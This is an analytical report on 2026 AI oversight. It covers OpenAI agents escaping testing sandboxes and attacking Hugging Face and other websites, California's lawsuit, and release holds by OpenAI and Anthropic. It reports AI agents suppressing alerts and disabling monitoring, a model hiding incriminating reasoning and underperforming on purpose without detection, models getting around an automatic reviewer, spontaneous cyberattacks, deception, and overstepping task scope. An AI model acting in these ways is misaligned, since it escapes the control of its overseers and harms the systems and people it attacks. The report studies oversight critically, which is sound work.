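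OpenAI then paused some of its training and planned changes to containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It also began reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training or testing, the kind of decision that had gone wrong in June. The security advisory firm IANS, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), found significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Its advisers thought OpenAI's account did not settle which controls and governance the whole industry should adopt.

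### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation, whose board runs the SSC, and the company the Foundation oversees.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it monitored them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its sandboxes could not contain the models. One of those policies was the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous, robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report.

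If the state proves this, the fault will have been that staff did not follow the policy, rather than that a rule was missing. Having another committee approve the same policy would not have helped much, but an internal auditor who checked whether the monitors were running might have.

The parties also differ over how OpenAI discovered the attack. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and then worked out the connection. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. A court may have to decide which version is right, and the answer would show whether OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked.

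OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Attorney General Bonta argues that the true number could be higher. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is accurate, even an outside overseer with the legal power to demand documents has been limited to what the company chose to disclose, like a board that depends on management's briefings.

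Monitoring may also be getting harder. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites this finding in the suit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A committee that relies on those monitors would then receive reassuring reports when it should be worried.

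OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers have had similar incidents. In a separate case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, makes claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But similar problems at other companies don't show whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

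California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from any unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, those penalties would total only $400,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

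### Too many overseers, too few, or none with power

None of these failures began because a large group of overseers could not agree. Axon's board had twelve members and reached a clear decision. Google's council never met. Microsoft did not wait for the Deployment Safety Board in India, so the board could not cause a delay there. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff decided to continue.

More overseers might have helped in June, if one of them had known about the earlier escape and been able to stop the test. At Axon, adding members would have changed nothing, because the chief executive could overrule them regardless of how many there were. DeepMind's founders needed an owner willing to share control, and the joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board needed a way to keep an unapproved model from running.

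OpenAI's November 2023 case is the hardest to classify. Four directors could legally act without consulting anyone, and they moved quickly because they were few. But hundreds of other people could undo their decision. One can argue that too few people took part at the start, or that too many could block the result. Under either reading, the decision needed the cooperation of more people than OpenAI's formal rules required.

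Published accounts probably overstate how often oversight fails. Reporters cover resignations and lawsuits, but they rarely hear about a product manager who drops a bad idea after a colleague objects. If a board quietly improved 30 products and lost one public argument, an outsider counting newspaper stories might find only the lost argument and conclude that the board had failed every time.

Outsiders can see that oversight succeeded in Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition, because the company's ethics board published its advice and Axon publicly accepted it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee works confidentially, so outsiders would not learn of a similar success, or of a needless delay, unless someone chose to reveal it.

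## When review delayed or stopped a model

Outsiders usually learn that a review changed something only when the developer announces that it has delayed, restricted or withheld a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have made several such announcements since May 2025. Each company generally explains what its staff found and how it responded, but seldom says who made the decision.

### Anthropic's early precautions

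In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, though its tests had not established that it could. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company called the decision precautionary and provisional. It added classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive and tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

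Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions and shared them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees had no vote on them. Anthropic announced no delay to the launch. The main expense was probably computing power, since an earlier research version of the classifiers had made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

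Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos. In an October 2026 post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that approved organisations could use Mythos. The restriction began months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain it. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he published it long after the decision.

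### OpenAI's holds in August 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development, expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework required the slowdown. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, after acting on preliminary evidence for more than three weeks.

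In a separate hold, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Astra was not involved in the breach, but some of its training also stopped. OpenAI cited both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for its restrictions, so it is hard to tell how long either alone would have delayed the model.

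Reviewers had good reason to worry about the test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests, experts watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of the computer running it.

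OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as its predecessor had in the Hugging Face incident. Staff gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get access within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also agreed to monitor every use of Astra with tools outside the company, which it said required significant computing power.

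OpenAI disclosed that Astra was worse than Sol on one safety measure, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That may have been the right judgement, but a reviewer who gave more weight to monitoring could have decided against release.

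Later evidence also complicated OpenAI's conclusion. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol in one test. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off for that test, so the figures do not describe the product customers use. They suggest, however, that OpenAI's own test, which it had modelled on the last incident, missed other situations in which Astra would attack without being asked.

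OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in its two main statements on the release, so those statements don't support the claim that the SSC cleared Astra. The officials who briefed reporters, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, both work for management. The SSC may well have reviewed Astra, but the release did not need its approval.

Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI had also put the model through a voluntary review by the American government, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* notes that the White House has not published the rules for these reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials asked for changes or lengthened the delay.

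### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again after a model it was training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company's monitoring caught the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting the models off from the internet.

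During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on its predecessors by being less prone to "laziness" when a task meets friction. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said there was a trade-off between avoiding this laziness and staying within scope.

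A test that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra shows where the two aims conflict. In the test, a model is doing office work when an automatic reviewer refuses one of its actions. The model can stop, look for a safer way to finish, try a similar command, or exploit a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. A model that always stops will pass, but customers will find it useless for long tasks. Training that rewards finishing may teach a model to look for a safer way or to get around the reviewer.

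OpenAI may have had less to lose by shelving GPT-6.1 than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and the company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

It was also under pressure. On the day it confirmed the decision, it apologised to Australia for responding slowly after its models accessed government websites without permission. The British institute's findings came out the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day.

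Jain told reporters that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro points out that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally, and most of its recent incidents had happened inside the company. The hold therefore protected customers, but the model may have continued to put others at risk.

Jackson credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. This objection applies even if the SAG recommended the hold and the SSC reviewed it, since neither is a public body.

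### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused for several weeks some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It had also halted cybersecurity tests by outside contractors. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

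Anthropic's next delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

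Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and to begin training its most sensitive models on isolated computers. It also dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

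Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The blog accepts that the company probably postponed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading.

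ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the company's postponement of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while suggesting that the whole industry did not need to slow down. An example used this way is weak evidence of how well Meta's reviewers can stop a launch.

### Who took the decisions

The table gives the clearest public indication of who was responsible for each hold.

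| Hold | Dates | Length | Who decided or spoke for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No announced delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under Anthropic's policy |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | About four months | Anthropic's chief executive |
| GPT-6 Astra's release | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days after the first warning | OpenAI's safety executives |
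| OpenAI's frontier training | July and August 2026 | Two weeks; the largest run resumed on 28 August | OpenAI's management, which briefed the SSC |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | August 2026 | Several weeks | Anthropic, as a company |
| OpenAI's most capable models in training | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI, as a company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's release | From 28 September 2026 | OpenAI withheld the model | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
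| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Anthropic's chief executive |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026 | Until misuse detection improves | Anthropic's chief executive |

OpenAI's two training pauses are over, although on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments from the first pause. Anthropic's pretraining delay and its hold on general releases were still in force in early December.

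Executives explained most of these decisions. OpenAI briefed the SSC after the Hugging Face breach, so the committee at least knew about one of the pauses. In the other cases, it is unclear whether a committee asked for the hold, agreed to it or learned of it afterwards. An executive who announces a hold may be presenting a committee's decision as the company's own, or may have made it before the committee met.

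### What a hold costs in competition

Amodei estimated that a few months separate the leading American developers. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As a rough calculation, if "a few months" means 90 days, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about 12% of that lead and its two-week pause about 16%. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 47% of a 90-day lead over an American competitor, but at most 23% of its lead over Chinese developers. Its four-month hold on Mythos would use up all of a 90-day lead.

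These percentages are probably too high for the training pauses, because a company that stops one run can often do other useful work. They are also based on the assumption that competitors kept training. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, so each lost less ground to the other than to a developer that did not pause.

Google was one company in a position to benefit from the delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Anthropic had its own products to sell, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A delay in pretraining does most of its commercial damage months later, when the finished model reaches the market after its competitors, so nobody can yet measure what this one cost.

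A week of delay may also mean more lost progress than it used to. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that stops completely for six weeks loses about as much progress as it would previously have made in twelve.

Investors' reactions are of little use in judging the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, so index funds had to buy its shares.

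OpenAI also says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to accept this without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Agreeing on those standards would itself take time and effort, but could make each later pause less damaging to the company that imposes it.

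### Did the reviews bind?

The holds of 2025 and 2026 can support the view that internal review constrains developers when the stakes are clear. OpenAI slowed Astra because a test result approached a threshold the company had written down more than a year earlier. It withheld GPT-6.1 after the model fell short in the company's own tests. Opus 4's extra safeguards and the restrictions on Mythos came before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also suspended employees' access to its long-running model by 20 July, the day it connected the breach to its own agents.

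A sceptic can reply that developers held back mainly after public incidents, or when they had something else to sell. Seven of the nine holds in the table came after the breach, in a little over four months. OpenAI had three other GPT-6 models on sale when it withheld GPT-6.1. Anthropic postponed a training run but released new products the same month. The earlier safeguards for Opus 4 did not delay its launch.

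Mythos fits the sceptic's account least well, because Anthropic gave up months of general sales without a known incident to respond to. But Anthropic still had other models to sell, and it could sell Mythos to approved customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

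The timing of the holds cannot show why they became more common. The incidents became public in the same months that models reached more dangerous levels of ability, and either could have caused more holds. The sceptic's explanation is also hard to disprove, because by late 2026 there had nearly always been a recent incident somewhere, and a large developer nearly always has another model on sale.

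If the SAG's dated minutes showed that it had recommended withholding GPT-6.1 before the September incidents became public, and that product managers had argued for release, this would be strong evidence that the review changed the outcome. If they showed that its members had been ready to approve the model until reporters began asking questions, the sceptic would have the better case. OpenAI could publish the dates, votes and any written dissent after a few months, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

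The minutes would have to cover released models as well as those the committee held back, because a list of only the models it stopped would make any committee look effective. Outsiders would learn more from cases where management released a model over members' objections, and from comparing decisions on two models with similar test results when only one had a ready substitute.

Developers could also give an outside party their planned dates in advance. If Anthropic had told METR in September when it planned to start pretraining, METR could now confirm the length of the delay without publishing anything about the model. If OpenAI also showed its outside assessors the SAG's recommendations, the assessors could check whether the SAG had asked for a hold before management announced one.
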